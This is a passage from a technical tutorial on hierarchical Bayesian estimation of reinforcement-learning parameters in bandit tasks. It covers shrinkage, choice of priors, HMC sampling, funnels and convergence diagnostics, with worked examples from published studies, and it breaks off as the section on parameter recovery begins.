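Suppose that an agent's own choices put a at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.6, and that the group mean is 0. If the uncertainty in the agent's estimate is roughly normal, the hierarchical estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w · (own estimate) + (1 − w) · μ, with w = σ² / (σ² + SE²)

| Group σ | Weight on the agent's own estimate | Estimate of a | Learning rate |
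|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The agent's choices are the same in every row, and fitting them alone gives a learning rate of 0.84. When the agents in the group hardly differ, the model treats almost all of this agent's deviation from the group mean as noise. More data reduce the shrinkage toward the group mean. With about four times as many choices, the standard error would fall to 0.3, and a group σ of 0.3 would give an estimate of 0.50 instead of 0.20.

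Vieider (2024), in *Bayesian Estimation of Decision Models*, notes that estimates shrink more the farther they are from the group mean. In the formula above, near and distant estimates move by the same fraction of their distance to the mean, so distant ones move by a larger amount.

The model estimates σ from how much the agents' individual estimates vary beyond what noise alone would produce. If those estimates have a standard deviation of 0.67 and each has a standard error of 0.6, the variance left for real differences between agents is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09, so σ is about 0.3.

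### When one distribution is wrong for the group

This calculation assumes that the agents are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing their choices, the researcher has no reason to expect a higher parameter from one agent than from another. Exchangeable agents may still differ a great deal. They are no longer exchangeable when the researcher knows something relevant about them, such as which of them are patients.

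Mixed subgroups are a common problem. Suppose half of the agents have a = −1 (α = 0.16) and the other half have a = 1 (α = 0.84). A single normal distribution would have μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the median learning rate would be 0.50, which no agent has. If each agent's estimate of a had a standard error of 0.6, the estimates would shrink towards this median and centre on learning rates of 0.23 and 0.77.

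*Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013) calls the assumption that all subjects come from one normal distribution "almost certainly violated" in psychiatric research, because people with the same diagnosis can differ in the process behind it. Researchers can check for subgroups they know about. Many of the cocaine users in Lim and colleagues' study were also dependent on opiates, so the researchers refitted the model with these users as a separate group and found no difference on any parameter.

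A single outlier can also change the estimates for all the other agents. Suppose 19 agents have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a twentieth agent has a true value of 3. The standard deviation of all 20 is about 0.72. The agent from the table, with an estimate of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.6, then shrinks to 0.65 instead of 0.20. One remedy is to replace the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which allows for one distant agent without widening the range for the rest. Vieider uses this distribution when he relates people's parameters to their gender and income.

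### Priors on the group mean

A Normal(0, 1) prior on the probit-scale group mean makes every median learning rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. A wider prior is less neutral because it favors medians near 0 and 1. Onysk and Seriès (2022), in *The effect of body image dissatisfaction on goal-directed decision making*, gave the group mean of the learning rate a Normal(0, 2.5) prior on the logit scale, which puts 24% of the prior probability on medians below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10% for a uniform prior.

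The study used a Normal(0, 100) prior for the group means of the inverse temperatures. For the two restricted to positive values, this prior gives only a 4% probability to a group mean below 5, but the estimates for the healthy group were around 1.5. The data could move the group mean this far from the prior because 32 healthy people and 35 with signs of disordered eating each completed 150 rounds in two versions of the task. With only a few agents and short records, the data might not be enough to do this.

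### Priors on the group spread

The group standard deviation σ is harder to estimate than the group mean μ, especially with few agents, so its prior matters more. The table continues the earlier example and gives the posterior median of σ under four priors, with a flat prior on μ. Each agent's own estimate has a standard error of 0.6, and the estimates vary as much as we would expect if the true σ were 0.3.

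| Prior on σ | 10 agents | 30 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 5 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Half-Cauchy(0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Half-normal(0, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Uniform from 1 to 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

With ten agents, the agent whose own estimate is 1.0 would have a hierarchical estimate of about 0.29 under the wide uniform prior and 0.05 under the half-normal. With 200 agents, the estimates are 0.19 and 0.14. The half-normal has thin tails, so it takes data from many agents to raise the estimate of σ above the values the prior favors.

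With ten agents, the wide uniform prior leaves a 5% probability that σ is nearly 1 or higher, because the data are too weak to rule out large values. The half-Cauchy(0, 1) reduces that probability without forcing σ down. Ahn and colleagues chose a half-Cauchy(0, 5) over a uniform prior in 2017 because it tends to give sharper and more reasonable estimates, but it is so flat over this range that it gives nearly the same results as the wide uniform prior.

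Half of the probability in the prior on σ lies above σ = 5 on the probit scale. With μ = 0 and σ = 5, 74% of agents would have a learning rate below 0.05 or above 0.95. A prior that looks uninformative for σ thus favors populations in which most agents learn either almost at once or hardly at all. Simulating a few hundred agents from the priors before fitting would reveal this.

Jahfari and Theeuwes (2016), in *Sensitivity to value-driven attention is predicted by how we learn from value*, used the prior in the last row of the table, restricting σ to between 1 and 1.5 on the probit scale when they fitted 20 people. Under this prior, σ cannot fall below 1, however many agents are fitted. In the example, the prior would leave the agent's estimate at about 0.75, so most of the noise in the agent's own estimate would remain. This matters because they went on to correlate individual learning rates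 with how much a coloured distractor slowed people down.

*Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning* (Kang, Moisa and colleagues, 2024) sets a less visible lower limit on the spread between agents. It uses a beta distribution for the group, which stays between 0 and 1 without any conversion, and caps its precision at 10. When the mean is 0.5, the group standard deviation therefore cannot fall below about 0.15. Such a limit would be a poor choice for repeated runs of a bandit algorithm with fixed settings, where the true spread is 0.

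The prior also has to fit the units of the parameter. Zhang and colleagues gave the σ of β, φ and κ the same half-Cauchy(0, 1) prior, although their estimates of β in the four-option task are around 0.1 and their estimates of φ and κ are several points. This prior is very wide for β and rather narrow for φ and κ.

### Upper limits on β

β needs more care than α because it has no natural maximum. An agent that almost always picks the best option fits β = 20 about as well as β = 200. Without a limit or a prior that discourages large values, a few such agents can drag the group distribution upwards.

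With the conversion β = U · Φ(b) and a Normal(0, 1) prior on μ_b, the prior on the group's median β is uniform between 0 and U. The upper limit U therefore affects the prior even if no agent's β comes near it. Ahn and colleagues set U to 5 for most of their models that have an inverse temperature. Jahfari and Theeuwes set it to 100, which puts 95% of the prior probability for the median above 5.

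Their estimate of the median β, fitted to all trials, was 4.95. A model with a limit of 5 could hardly have represented it, since half of the agents would need a β between 4.95 and 5. The limit of 100 also has a drawback. A median of 4.95 lies at −1.65 on their probit scale, and the smallest σ they allowed is 1. One standard deviation either side of the median therefore covers at least the range from β = 0.4 to β = 26, or from nearly random choice to nearly perfect consistency.

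Ahn and colleagues recommend the scaled conversion when the upper limit U is below about 20, and the exponential otherwise. They also check that the estimates are not close to the limit, where they would reflect the limit more than the agent. A sensible limit depends on the units of reward, because β does.

### The cocaine study as a full specification

Lim and colleagues describe their model in enough detail to rebuild it. In each of 96 rounds, participants saw one of six animal pictures and learned which of two buttons earned points. The correct button never changed. In the best-fitting model, each parameter has one group mean for cocaine users and another for controls, and each person's value is their group's mean plus a normally distributed deviation.

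| Parameter | Prior on each group mean | Prior on the standard deviation | Allowed range | Cocaine users minus controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Beta(1.1, 1.1) | Half-normal(0, 0.17) | 0 to 1 | −0.035 (−0.064 to −0.010) |
| β | Gamma(4.82, 0.88) | Half-normal(0, 2) | 0 or more | 1.58 (−1.02 to 4.51) |
| κ | Normal(0, 1) | Half-normal(0, 0.17) | any value | −0.02 (−0.141 to 0.089) |

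The Beta(1.1, 1.1) prior is almost flat and falls to zero only at the very ends. The gamma prior comes from earlier work on inverse temperatures. In Stan, which they used, 0.88 is a rate, so the prior mean is 5.5. In some other programs it is a scale, which would give a mean of 4.2. Anyone copying a gamma prior from a paper should therefore check which convention applies.

Unlike hBayesDM, this model keeps the parameters on their natural scale, with hard limits. The result is easy to interpret because −0.035 is simply a difference in learning rates. On the probit scale, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a learning-rate difference of 0.04 near α = 0.5 but only 0.018 near α = 0.1. The drawback of the natural scale is that a normal distribution around a low learning rate runs into the limit at 0.

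The prior on the spread of κ is the tightest in the table. It puts 95% probability on a standard deviation below 0.33. At 0.33, two people one standard deviation apart differ in their odds of repeating a choice by a factor of 1.4. The prior on the group mean of κ is wider and allows values of 1 or 2 in either direction. Data from 123 people can probably correct a spread prior that is too tight, but data from 15 people may not.

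### Which agents share a group

Lim and colleagues gave each group its own mean. If they had instead put all 123 people in one group and compared the estimates by diagnosis afterwards, the shared distribution would have pulled the two sets of estimates together. For example, if the true group means are 0.3 apart, with a σ of 0.3 within each group and a standard error of 0.6 per agent, the groups' average estimates end up only 0.07 apart.

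Valton, Wise and Robinson (2020) measured the size of this problem in *Recommendations for Bayesian hierarchical model specifications for case-control studies in mental health*. They simulated patients and controls playing a bandit task with drifting payoffs, varied how much the two groups' learning rates overlapped, and fitted each data set both ways. The table gives the average error in the estimated size of the group difference.

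| Agents per group | Rounds per agent | One shared distribution | One distribution per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | −29% | +8% |
| 15 | 200 | −18% | +9% |
| 50 | 40 | −64% | +28% |
| 15 | 40 | −64% | +29% |

Valton and colleagues recommend fitting a separate distribution to each group instead of one shared distribution, and their results support this for detecting differences between groups. With 50 agents and 200 rounds, separate distributions missed 1.8% of real differences, compared with 6.0% for the shared one. They also gave more false alarms (2.7% compared with 0.5%), so a researcher who mainly worries about those has some reason to prefer the shared distribution. Separate distributions overstated the difference because they shrink the agents within each group towards one another, which makes the gap between groups look larger relative to the spread within them. Having few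 rounds per agent caused far more error than having few agents.

Measures of predictive fit may not show whether to use a single distribution for everyone or one per group. In *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay*, a model with one distribution per age group fitted better than a model with a single distribution, by 186 points on WAIC, a score that estimates how well a model predicts new data. But in simulations by Valton and colleagues, WAIC did not reliably favour either structure, even though the two gave quite different estimates of the group differences.

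A third level can link the groups by drawing their means from a shared distribution, so that the means shrink towards each other by an amount the model learns. This requires enough groups to estimate the spread between them. Vieider fits people's valuations of lotteries in 30 countries and estimates the standard deviation between countries at 0.036 (90% interval 0.029 to 0.046). Two groups provide almost no information about this spread, and Valton and colleagues warn that with only patients and controls the result would depend on strong priors.

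When the same agents play in several sessions or conditions, separate distributions throw away information. *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* used a separate set of priors for each of two anxiety groups in each of six blocks, or 12 sets in all. One person's choices in the first block then contribute nothing to the estimate for the same person in the second. A nested model keeps the connection:

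a_is ~ Normal(m_i, τ) and m_i ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here m_i is person i's typical value, a_is is the value in session s, and τ is how much a person's value varies between sessions. Kang and colleagues used a simpler link for 30 people who each played after magnetic stimulation of each of two brain areas. They gave each person one rate for learning how predictable another player was, and divided it by an extra parameter in one of the two conditions.

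Zhang and colleagues treat all human participants as one group, and the runs of each language model or algorithm as a separate group. Runs of one language model with the same prompt and settings are exchangeable almost by design. But their σ describes how much that model's behaviour varies from run to run, while the σ for people describes how much individuals differ.

### Full sampling and quicker methods

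*Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines* compared hierarchical estimation with separate maximum-likelihood fits on simulated gambling choices, with 148 to 296 rounds per agent. Both methods recovered the order of the agents' true parameters reasonably well, with rank correlations above 0.64. The study used rank correlations because outliers in the maximum-likelihood estimates distorted ordinary correlations.

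Empirical Bayes lies between separate fits and full sampling. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* used the common version, expectation–maximisation, which repeats two steps:

1. Find the best estimate for each agent, given its choices and the current group distribution.
2. Reset the mean and variance of the group distribution to the values that best fit all the agents, and return to step 1 until nothing changes.

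The procedure is fast and prevents extreme estimates, which was its main purpose in that study. It estimates a single value for each of μ and σ, then treats both as known. This does little harm with 200 agents but can cause serious errors with few, because the most likely σ is exactly 0 whenever the agents' estimates vary no more than noise would make them. In the running example, where the true σ is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.6, this would happen in about 47% of studies with ten agents, 27% with thirty and 2% with 200. Every agent in such a study would receive the same estimate. Full sampling averages over all plausible values of σ, so it keeps some difference between the agents.

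A researcher can also estimate the single most probable combination of all parameters in the full model. This requires a suitable prior on σ, because the probability density can grow without limit as σ approaches 0 and the agents' values converge. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age* used this method with lognormal priors centred on 0.5 for almost all the standard deviations. These priors put 95% of their probability between 0.25 and 0.99 and almost none near 0.

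A group distribution can also come from a separate data set. Van Geen and Gerraty offer hierarchical models as an alternative to this earlier approach. Full sampling tends to recover group parameters well when the simulated agents follow the model. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, 30 of 32 group parameters fell within their 95% credible intervals.

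The gain for individual agents depends on what the estimates are for. Katahira's *How hierarchical models improve point estimates of model parameters* (2016) examines this question. With a σ of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.6 for every agent, shrinkage cuts the typical error from 0.6 to 0.27. The correlation between estimated and true values stays at 0.45, because every estimate moves the same fraction of the way to the mean. This kind of shrinkage therefore doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether fast learners are also more anxious.

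Shrinkage improves the correlation when some agents have better data than others. If half the agents have a standard error of 0.3 and the other half 0.9, shrinkage raises the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, because the model discounts the noisier half more heavily. Unequal records are common in studies of patients and animals. Runs of a language model usually have the same number of rounds, but some still give more precise estimates of α and β than others, depending on the rewards the model happened to receive.

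## Sampling the posterior and checking the sampler

Multiplying the likelihood by the priors, as in the previous section, gives the posterior only up to a constant. That constant is the total of the product over every possible set of parameter values, and no formula gives it for a model that combines softmax choices with normal group distributions. Adding it up by brute force is also infeasible, because ten candidate values for each of the 64 unknowns in a study of thirty agents would give 10⁶⁴ combinations.

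Researchers draw samples from the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from some set of parameter values and moves at random from one set to the next, following rules that make it visit each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The visited values, called a chain, approximate the posterior. If 30% of the draws have a learning rate α above 0.5, the posterior probability that α exceeds 0.5 is about 30%.

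### A Metropolis step by hand

The simplest rule is the Metropolis algorithm. For the earlier agent with three choices, we fix β at 3 and give α a uniform prior from 0 to 1, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood. The chain is at α = 0.6, where the likelihood is 0.141.

1. Propose a new value by adding a random number to the current one, say α = 0.8. The likelihood there is 0.175, which is higher, so the chain moves.
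2. Propose again from 0.8, say α = 0.5, where the likelihood is 0.131. The ratio 0.131/0.175 is 0.75, so the chain moves with probability 0.75. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.83, and rejects the move.

The chain so far is 0.6, 0.8, 0.8. The rejected move adds the second 0.8, and repeats like this give more probable values a larger share of the draws. The unknown total cancels in the ratio, so we don't have to calculate it.

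With many parameters, a large random jump almost always lands somewhere improbable, so a Metropolis sampler has to take small steps and explores the posterior slowly. *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026), a survey of samplers for hierarchical models, compares how computation grows with the number of parameters in an idealised case where the parameters are independent and similar. Sixteen times as many parameters require about 256 times as much computation with Metropolis, but only about 32 times as much with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

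### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the No-U-Turn sampler

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the log posterior to propose distant values that are still probable. It treats the negative log posterior, U, as the height of a landscape and the current parameter values as the position of a puck that slides over it without friction. Each iteration gives the puck a random momentum, p, simulates its slide in small time steps, and accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)). H is U plus the kinetic energy, p²/2, and ΔH is the change in H over the slide.

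For example, suppose the posterior of a parameter θ is a standard normal distribution, so U = θ²/2 and the slope is θ. The puck starts at θ = 1 with p = 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. One step has three parts:

1. Half a step for the push: p = 0.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.
2. A full step for the position: θ = 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.125.
3. Another half step for the push: p = 0.25 − 0.25 × 1.125 = −0.03.

H rises from 0.625 to 0.633, so the chain would accept this point with probability 0.99. In an exact simulation H would stay constant and the chain would accept every proposal, so rejections come only from the numerical error of taking finite steps.

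If the steps are too large, the error grows without limit. With a step size of 2.5 and the same start, θ goes to −0.9, then 2.7, then −10.7. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (Betancourt and Girolami, 2013) gives the condition for a stable simulation, which is a step size below 2s for a normal posterior with standard deviation s and the simple kinetic energy used here.

Taking too few steps brings back the slow random walk, and taking too many wastes computation as the path returns to where it began. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) introduced a method that sets the number of steps automatically. The method keeps doubling the path, forwards or backwards at random, until the two ends start to turn back towards each other, and then picks a point from along the path. The tree depth is the number of doublings. Stan, the program behind hBayesDM, uses a version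 of this sampler and by default stops at a depth of 10, or about a thousand steps. *The Seven-parameter Diffusion Model*, which fits choices together with response times, lowered the limit to 5, or about thirty steps, which made sampling faster and still gave good convergence.

Stan starts with a warm-up, whose draws it discards. During the warm-up, it adjusts the step size until the average acceptance probability is near 0.8, and it estimates the scale of each parameter so that one step size suits them all. In theory, an acceptance probability of 0.65 is the most efficient, but Betancourt and Girolami found that simulated paths began to diverge at that value in a hierarchical test problem with 51 parameters.

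In *Troubleshooting Bayesian Cognitive Models*, a guide for psychologists, Baribault and Collins (2023) advise running at least four chains of 2,000 iterations each, with at least the first 500 for warm-up. They suggest starting with much shorter runs. A run of 50 warm-up and 50 kept iterations shows whether the code works, and a run of 150 warm-up and 500 kept iterations often reveals problems without the hours of waiting for a full run.

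### Gibbs sampling in JAGS

Older studies mostly used Gibbs sampling, which updates one parameter or block at a time by drawing from its distribution given the current values of all the others. The free program JAGS automates this, and some groups still use it, including Kang and colleagues in their 2024 brain-stimulation study. JAGS can also directly sample discrete quantities, such as which of two strategies an agent follows, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo cannot because it needs the slope of the posterior, which is undefined for discrete quantities.

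Gibbs sampling is slow for hierarchical models because σ and the agents' parameters depend on each other. Each is drawn with the other held fixed, so in one round σ can hardly move and the agents' values can hardly spread out. According to Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, the number of rounds needed to cross the posterior of σ once is about 1/w² or the number of agents, whichever is smaller, where w is the weight on an agent's own estimate in the shrinkage formula. In the running example, σ is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.6, so w is 0.2 and crossing takes about 25 rounds with 200 agents. If σ were 0.1, it would take about 200. Baribault and Collins therefore expect to need 10,000 to 100,000 draws from JAGS where 1,000 to 2,000 from Stan would be enough.

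### The funnel

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves all the parameters at once, but the shape of hierarchical posteriors causes it a different problem. Each agent's parameter stays in a narrow band around the group mean when σ is small and can spread out when σ is large, so a plot of that parameter against log σ looks like a funnel that narrows as σ decreases.

Suppose an agent's own data have a standard error of 0.6. If σ is 0.6, the agent's parameter has a posterior standard deviation of 0.42, so the step size can be as large as 0.85. If σ is 0.02, the posterior standard deviation is 0.02 and the step size can be no larger than 0.04. The warm-up sets a single step size for the whole posterior. If that step suits large values of σ, the simulation breaks down near small values and the chain rarely reaches them. The draws then contain too few small values of σ, so the study overestimates how much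 agents differ and shrinks their estimates too little.

The usual remedy is the non-centred form mentioned in the previous section. Instead of sampling each agent's parameter θ_i directly from Normal(μ, σ), which is the centred form, the program samples a standardised value z_i and computes

θ_i = μ + σ · z_i, with z_i ~ Normal(0, 1)

The prior standard deviation of z_i is then 1 for any σ. The table shows the posterior standard deviation of the sampled quantity for given values of μ and σ. The standard error is 0.6 for the weak data and 0.05 for the strong data, which would require over a hundred times as many choices.

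| Data | Sampled quantity | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | θ_i (centred) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Weak | z_i (non-centred) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Strong | θ_i (centred) | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Strong | z_i (non-centred) | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A single step size works well when the numbers in a row are similar. This favours the non-centred form when the data are weak and the centred form when they are strong, because with strong data the choices fix θ_i almost exactly, so z_i = (θ_i − μ)/σ must shrink or grow as σ changes. *Incomplete Reparameterizations and Equivalent Metrics* (2019) describes this dependence on σ as a second funnel that the non-centred form creates.

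Betancourt and Girolami timed both forms on simulated data from 800 groups. The standard deviation between groups was 3 and the measurement error in each group was 10, so each group's data were only weakly informative. The table gives the seconds of computing per effectively independent draw.

| Sampler | Centred | Non-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis | 1,220 | 1.44 |
| Gibbs | 297 | 1.95 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 16.2 | 0.029 |

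Rewriting the model in non-centred form made Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about 550 times faster. The centred form needed a target acceptance rate of 0.999 and a million iterations after warm-up to give trustworthy results, compared with 0.8 and 50,000 for the non-centred form.

Bandit studies with a few dozen to a few hundred choices per agent usually have weak data in this sense, so the non-centred form is a sensible default. The centred form suits agents with thousands of informative choices, such as a monkey tested daily for months, though Betancourt and Girolami point out that researchers with that much data often hardly need a hierarchical model. For data sets that contain both kinds of agent, Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida suggest choosing a form for each agent, or a compromise between the two forms. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* (2026)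 proposes adjusting the sampler's kinetic energy so that it explores a centred model as if it were non-centred.

### R-hat

Because a single chain can look healthy while missing part of the posterior, researchers run several from different starting points and compare them. R-hat measures how well they match. The software splits each chain in half and computes W, the average variance within the halves, and V, the variance of the halves' means. For long chains,

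R-hat ≈ √(1 + V/W)

If all the halves cover the same range, V is close to 0 and R-hat is close to 1.

For years researchers accepted any R-hat below 1.1. By the formula, that limit allows the chains' means to have a standard deviation 46% as large as the posterior's, while a limit of 1.01 allows 14%. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends 1.01 because R-hat can drop below 1.1 well before the chains have converged, for instance when they all move to the centre of the posterior first and spread out later.

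They also changed how R-hat is calculated. In their simulations with four chains of 1,000 draws, the old version stayed near 1 when one chain had only a third of the variance of the others, as happens when a chain stays out of the tails. The new version replaces the draws with their ranks and also compares the chains by how far their draws lie from the median, which detected the faulty chain. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, compare the chains at each quantile and detect some failures that other versions miss.

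When R-hat is too high, Baribault and Collins advise looking at how the chains behave before changing anything. Longer warm-up helps if the chains are still moving away from their starting points, but not with parameters that the data cannot separate, such as β and ρ.

### Effective sample size

Successive draws resemble each other, so 6,000 draws carry less information than 6,000 independent ones. The effective sample size corrects for this:

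ESS = N / (1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …))

The effective sample size is N / (1 + 2Σr_k), where N is the number of draws and r_k is the correlation between draws k steps apart. If r₁ is 0.8, r₂ is 0.64 and so on, the sum is 4 and the divisor is 9, so the effective sample size of 6,000 draws is about 670. Stan's chains can also alternate between the two sides of the posterior, which makes some correlations negative and can raise the effective sample size above N.

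Vehtari and colleagues recommend an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 400, which is 50 for each half of four chains. The standard error of the estimated posterior mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by √ESS, so an ESS of 400 reduces it to 5% of that standard deviation. Interval limits are estimated less precisely because few draws lie near them. With 400 effective draws, an estimated probability of 97.5% that a parameter is above 0 has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A second run could easily give 96.5%, and a 95% interval that barely excluded 0 in the first run would then include it. Vehtari and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting a tail ESS, the lower of the effective sample sizes at the 5% and 95% quantiles.

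If R-hat is fine and the effective sample size is only moderately low, running more iterations will fix it. If the effective sample size barely grows with more draws, the model probably needs rewriting.

### Divergent transitions and other warnings

A divergent transition is an iteration in which H changes by more than a preset threshold along the simulated path. This happens where the posterior curves too sharply for the step size. The chain is probably missing that region, so the draws may be biased even if R-hat is close to 1. In a hierarchical model, plotting the divergent draws against log σ usually shows them clustered at small σ, which identifies the funnel as the cause.

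The standard example is the eight schools problem, which estimates a treatment effect in each of eight schools. Vehtari and colleagues fitted it in centred and non-centred forms, with cautious settings. The centred form produced many divergent transitions and an effective sample size of only 67 for the standard deviation between schools. The non-centred form produced no divergences and passed every check.

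Raising the target acceptance rate, for example from 0.8 to 0.95, makes the sampler's steps smaller and sometimes removes the divergences. Betancourt and Girolami recommend raising it until the estimates stop changing and divergences are rare. If divergences persist, the researcher should switch to the non-centred form or use a prior that makes extreme values of σ less likely.

Stan has two other warnings specific to this sampler. Reaching the maximum tree depth means paths ended before they turned back, which mainly makes sampling less efficient. A low value of the energy diagnostic E-BFMI, usually below 0.3, means the random pushes do not change H enough for the chain to explore the tails.

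According to *A tutorial for estimating Bayesian hierarchical mixture models* (2025), Stan warns about R-hat only above 1.05, so users who rely on warnings alone can miss runs that fail the 1.01 limit.

### Trace plots and rank plots

A trace plot shows the sampled values of one parameter in order, with a line for each chain. Healthy chains overlap in a dense, level band that Baribault and Collins compare to a fuzzy caterpillar. They describe several unhealthy patterns:

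- **One chain drifts up or down.** It has not reached its stable range, so the first remedy is to double the warm-up.
- **Each chain is level, but at a different height.** The model probably has parameters that the data cannot tell apart. A more informative prior may help, or the experiment may be unable to separate them.
- **A chain repeats one value for a long stretch.** This often happens to σ near 0, and the funnel is the likely cause.
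- **A chain moves in long, slow waves.** Successive draws are highly correlated, and the effective sample size will be low.

In a trace plot of thousands of draws, the lines can merge into a thick band that hides a stuck chain. Rank plots avoid this by ranking the draws from all the chains together and showing a histogram of ranks for each chain. The histograms are roughly flat when the chains mix well, and a stuck chain produces a spike.

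Baribault and Collins demonstrate these checks on a bandit model with a learning rate, an inverse temperature and forgetting. They simulated thirty participants who each played four blocks of twenty rounds with three options. Their first version of the model draws each participant's parameters directly from a normal distribution cut off at the allowed limits, as many published models do. This version reliably fails most of the checks. They provide code for it and for a repaired version. A run that passes every check can still come from a model that describes the agents badly.

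### From draws to reported numbers

The posterior estimates in a results section are summaries of the draws. The table lists ten draws of a group's μ and σ on the probit scale, along with the median learning rate Φ(μ) and the mean learning rate Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)) computed from each draw.

| Draw | μ | σ | Median α | Mean α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.62 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2 | −0.41 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
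| 3 | −0.75 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 5 | −0.33 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 6 | −0.58 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 7 | −0.69 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 8 | −0.47 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 9 | −0.20 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 10 | −0.55 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

- **Group mean.** The average of the last column is 0.32, the estimate of the group's mean learning rate.
- **Group standard deviation.** The average of the σ column is 0.40, on the probit scale.
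- **Credible interval.** Dropping the lowest and highest of the ten values leaves an 80% interval, from 0.25 to 0.37 for the median learning rate and from 0.28 to 0.52 for σ.
- **Probability of exceeding a value.** Two of the ten draws have a median learning rate above 0.35, so the estimated probability is 0.2.

Some papers report a highest-density interval instead, which is the narrowest range that contains the stated share of the draws. For the median learning rate, the narrowest range that contains eight of the ten draws runs from 0.23 to 0.34. The two kinds of interval differ when the posterior is lopsided, as it often is for σ, so papers should state which one they use.

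The mean learning rate depends on both μ and σ, so researchers have to compute it within each row before averaging. They get a posterior for any other combination of parameters, such as the product αβ, in the same way. A real analysis uses the same steps with thousands of draws.

### Settings in published studies

| Source | Program | Chains | Warm-up per chain | Kept per chain | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
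| *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* | Stan, through hBayesDM | 4 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Kang and colleagues | JAGS | 3 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| *The Seven-parameter Diffusion Model* | Stan | 4 | 150 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Vehtari and colleagues, examples | Stan | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Baribault and Collins, advice | Stan or PyMC | 4 | 500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |

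The totals do not show which study sampled its posterior best, because draws from different samplers carry different amounts of information. Kang and colleagues kept only every fifth draw of the 30,000 in each chain to reduce the correlation between draws. Baribault and Collins note that statisticians no longer recommend this because it discards information. The diffusion study started with its short runs, then reran any fit that had not converged, up to seven times, with longer warm-ups.

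*Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty*, published in October 2026, accepted R-hat values up to 1.05, which allows the chains' means to vary by about a third of the posterior's standard deviation. This limit may be harmless if a study's actual values are much lower, so reporting the highest R-hat and the lowest effective sample size is more useful than reporting the limits.

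### Faster approximations

Sampling can take hours for a large study, which may be too slow for a researcher who wants to fit hundreds of simulated data sets. Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The researcher chooses a simple family of distributions, often the normal, and an optimiser finds the member closest to the posterior. This is much faster, but funnels cause problems here too. *Model-Informed Flows for Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that even a normal distribution with correlations between all the parameters matches a funnel's shape poorly. The non-centred form helps when the data are weak, because the posterior of the z values is then close to normal.

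Other methods approximate only part of the problem. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior of the agents' parameters, given μ and σ, with a normal distribution around its peak. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then samples only the group parameters, which for thirty agents would mean 4 unknowns instead of 64. The approximation is probably poorest for agents with short records, whose likelihoods can be very lopsided, as in the three-choice example. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida advise checking the error by simulation. They also describe Pathfinder, which shortens the warm-up by using a quick variational fit to find good starting points, while the usual sampler still produces the final draws.

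To train a neural estimator, the researcher simulates many thousands of agents with known parameters and teaches a neural network to turn a record of choices into an approximate posterior. Training is slow, but each new fit then takes a fraction of a second. The network is reliable only for records like those it was trained on, and it can give a narrow posterior around the wrong value for an agent that behaves unlike any simulated one.

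A related approach trains a neural network to approximate only the likelihood and still samples the posterior with MCMC. HSSM, a Python program for models of choices and response times, supports this. *cpm*, a 2026 paper on modelling software for computational psychiatry, lists HSSM and the R package EMC2 as state of the art for those models. The approach helps most when the likelihood has no formula or is slow to compute. The likelihood of the delta rule with softmax can be computed exactly and quickly, so a single bandit study gains little from approximating it.

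## Testing the model on simulated agents and simulated choices

Researchers use simulations to test whether a task has enough rounds to estimate a learning rate precisely, and whether the agents they study behave like the model. Sampler checks such as R-hat do not test either. To check the estimates, researchers simulate agents with known parameters, fit the model to their choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. To check the model, they fit it to the real agents' choices, simulate new choices from it, and compare the two.

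### Parameter recovery

Parameter recovery has four steps:

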